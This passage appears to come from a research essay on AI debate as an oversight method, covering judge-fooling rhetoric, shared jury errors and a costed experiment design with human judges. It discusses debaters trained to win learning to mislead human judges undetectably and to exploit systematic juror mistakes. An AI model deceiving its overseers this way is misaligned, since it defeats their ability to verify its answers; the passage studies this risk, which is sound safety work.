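The figure may be higher than for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. But this selection makes the experiment more relevant to trained debaters, since training also favours whatever moves a judge. The result also suggests that some of what persuades models persuades people.

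As debaters improve, rhetoric could sway judges less, because stronger opponents can point out rhetorical tricks, or more, because stronger debaters can use subtler ones. Nobody has yet measured which happens with human judges.

#### Errors that judges share

Random mistakes by judges slow training but don't favour either side for long. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a debater can learn to cause them. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

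A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested this with model judges that marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest models mostly failed on the same questions.

Human juries did better in the study by Carro and colleagues, where combining three people's votes raised accuracy after a debate. But those debaters were not trying to defeat a jury. Suppose training teaches a debater to find arguments that fool each juror 60% of the time. If the jurors' errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong about 65% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds helps only if arguments that fool most of them become hard to find. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern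 average performance with assigned statements, not the worst claims a hostile debater might find.

### What a test with human judges would need

To test whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate, researchers would have to vary the debaters' strength while keeping the questions and the judges the same. The debaters should come from one family of models, or from successive stages of one model's training, to minimize differences in style. Researchers should rank them by strength before any judging begins, using a measure such as how often each model answers the questions correctly with full access to the evidence. If they ranked debaters by persuasiveness instead, they could not tell whether greater knowledge or greater persuasiveness had changed the judges' accuracy.

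An experiment needs about 900 judgments at each level of debater strength to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in judges' accuracy from 80% to 85%. Four levels would need 3,600. With 225 questions, 100 judges could each see 36 different ones, nine at each level, so that each question receives four judgments at each level. Differences in the judges' skill and the questions' difficulty would then largely cancel out.

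At the pace of Khan and colleagues' judges, who took at least nine minutes per judgment, this would take each person five to six hours. At the same pay of $35 an hour, the judges would cost a little under $20,000 in total. AI companies and many universities could afford that, so cost alone does not explain why nobody has done it.

The two middle levels of debater strength are there to show whether accuracy rises at first and later falls, which a comparison of only the weakest and strongest debaters could miss. They would hardly improve the chance of detecting a steady rise.

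A fuller experiment would include consultancy at every skill level, since the case for debate is partly that judges should become less accurate with consultancy as the AI gets more skilled. The sample size depends on how much less accurate they become. If accuracy with debate rises from 80% to 85% while accuracy with consultancy stays at 75%, researchers would need about 2,100 judgments for each protocol at each of the two levels they compare. If accuracy with consultancy instead falls from 75% to 70%, the gap between the protocols grows by 10 points rather than 5, and researchers would need only about 540.

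It would also help to strengthen one debater at a time. The scaling claim requires that strengthening only the honest debater improve judges' accuracy more than strengthening only the dishonest one reduces it. Another group of judges could see just the quotations that each side chose. If their accuracy rose as quickly as that of judges who read the full debates, stronger debaters would be helping mainly by finding better evidence.

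The choice of questions matters more now than it did in 2024. Khan and colleagues' judges were already right 88% of the time on QuALITY, so their accuracy has little room to rise. Longer documents or technical problems would leave more room, if experts could agree on the answers.

Finally, the test should include debaters trained to win, because models that only follow a prompt may argue weakly for a false answer or admit that it is false. Researchers could save copies of a debater at several points as it trains against a model judge, then have people judge debates between each pair of copies. If human accuracy fell while the model judge's stayed level, the debaters would have learned to mislead people in a way the model judge could not detect.
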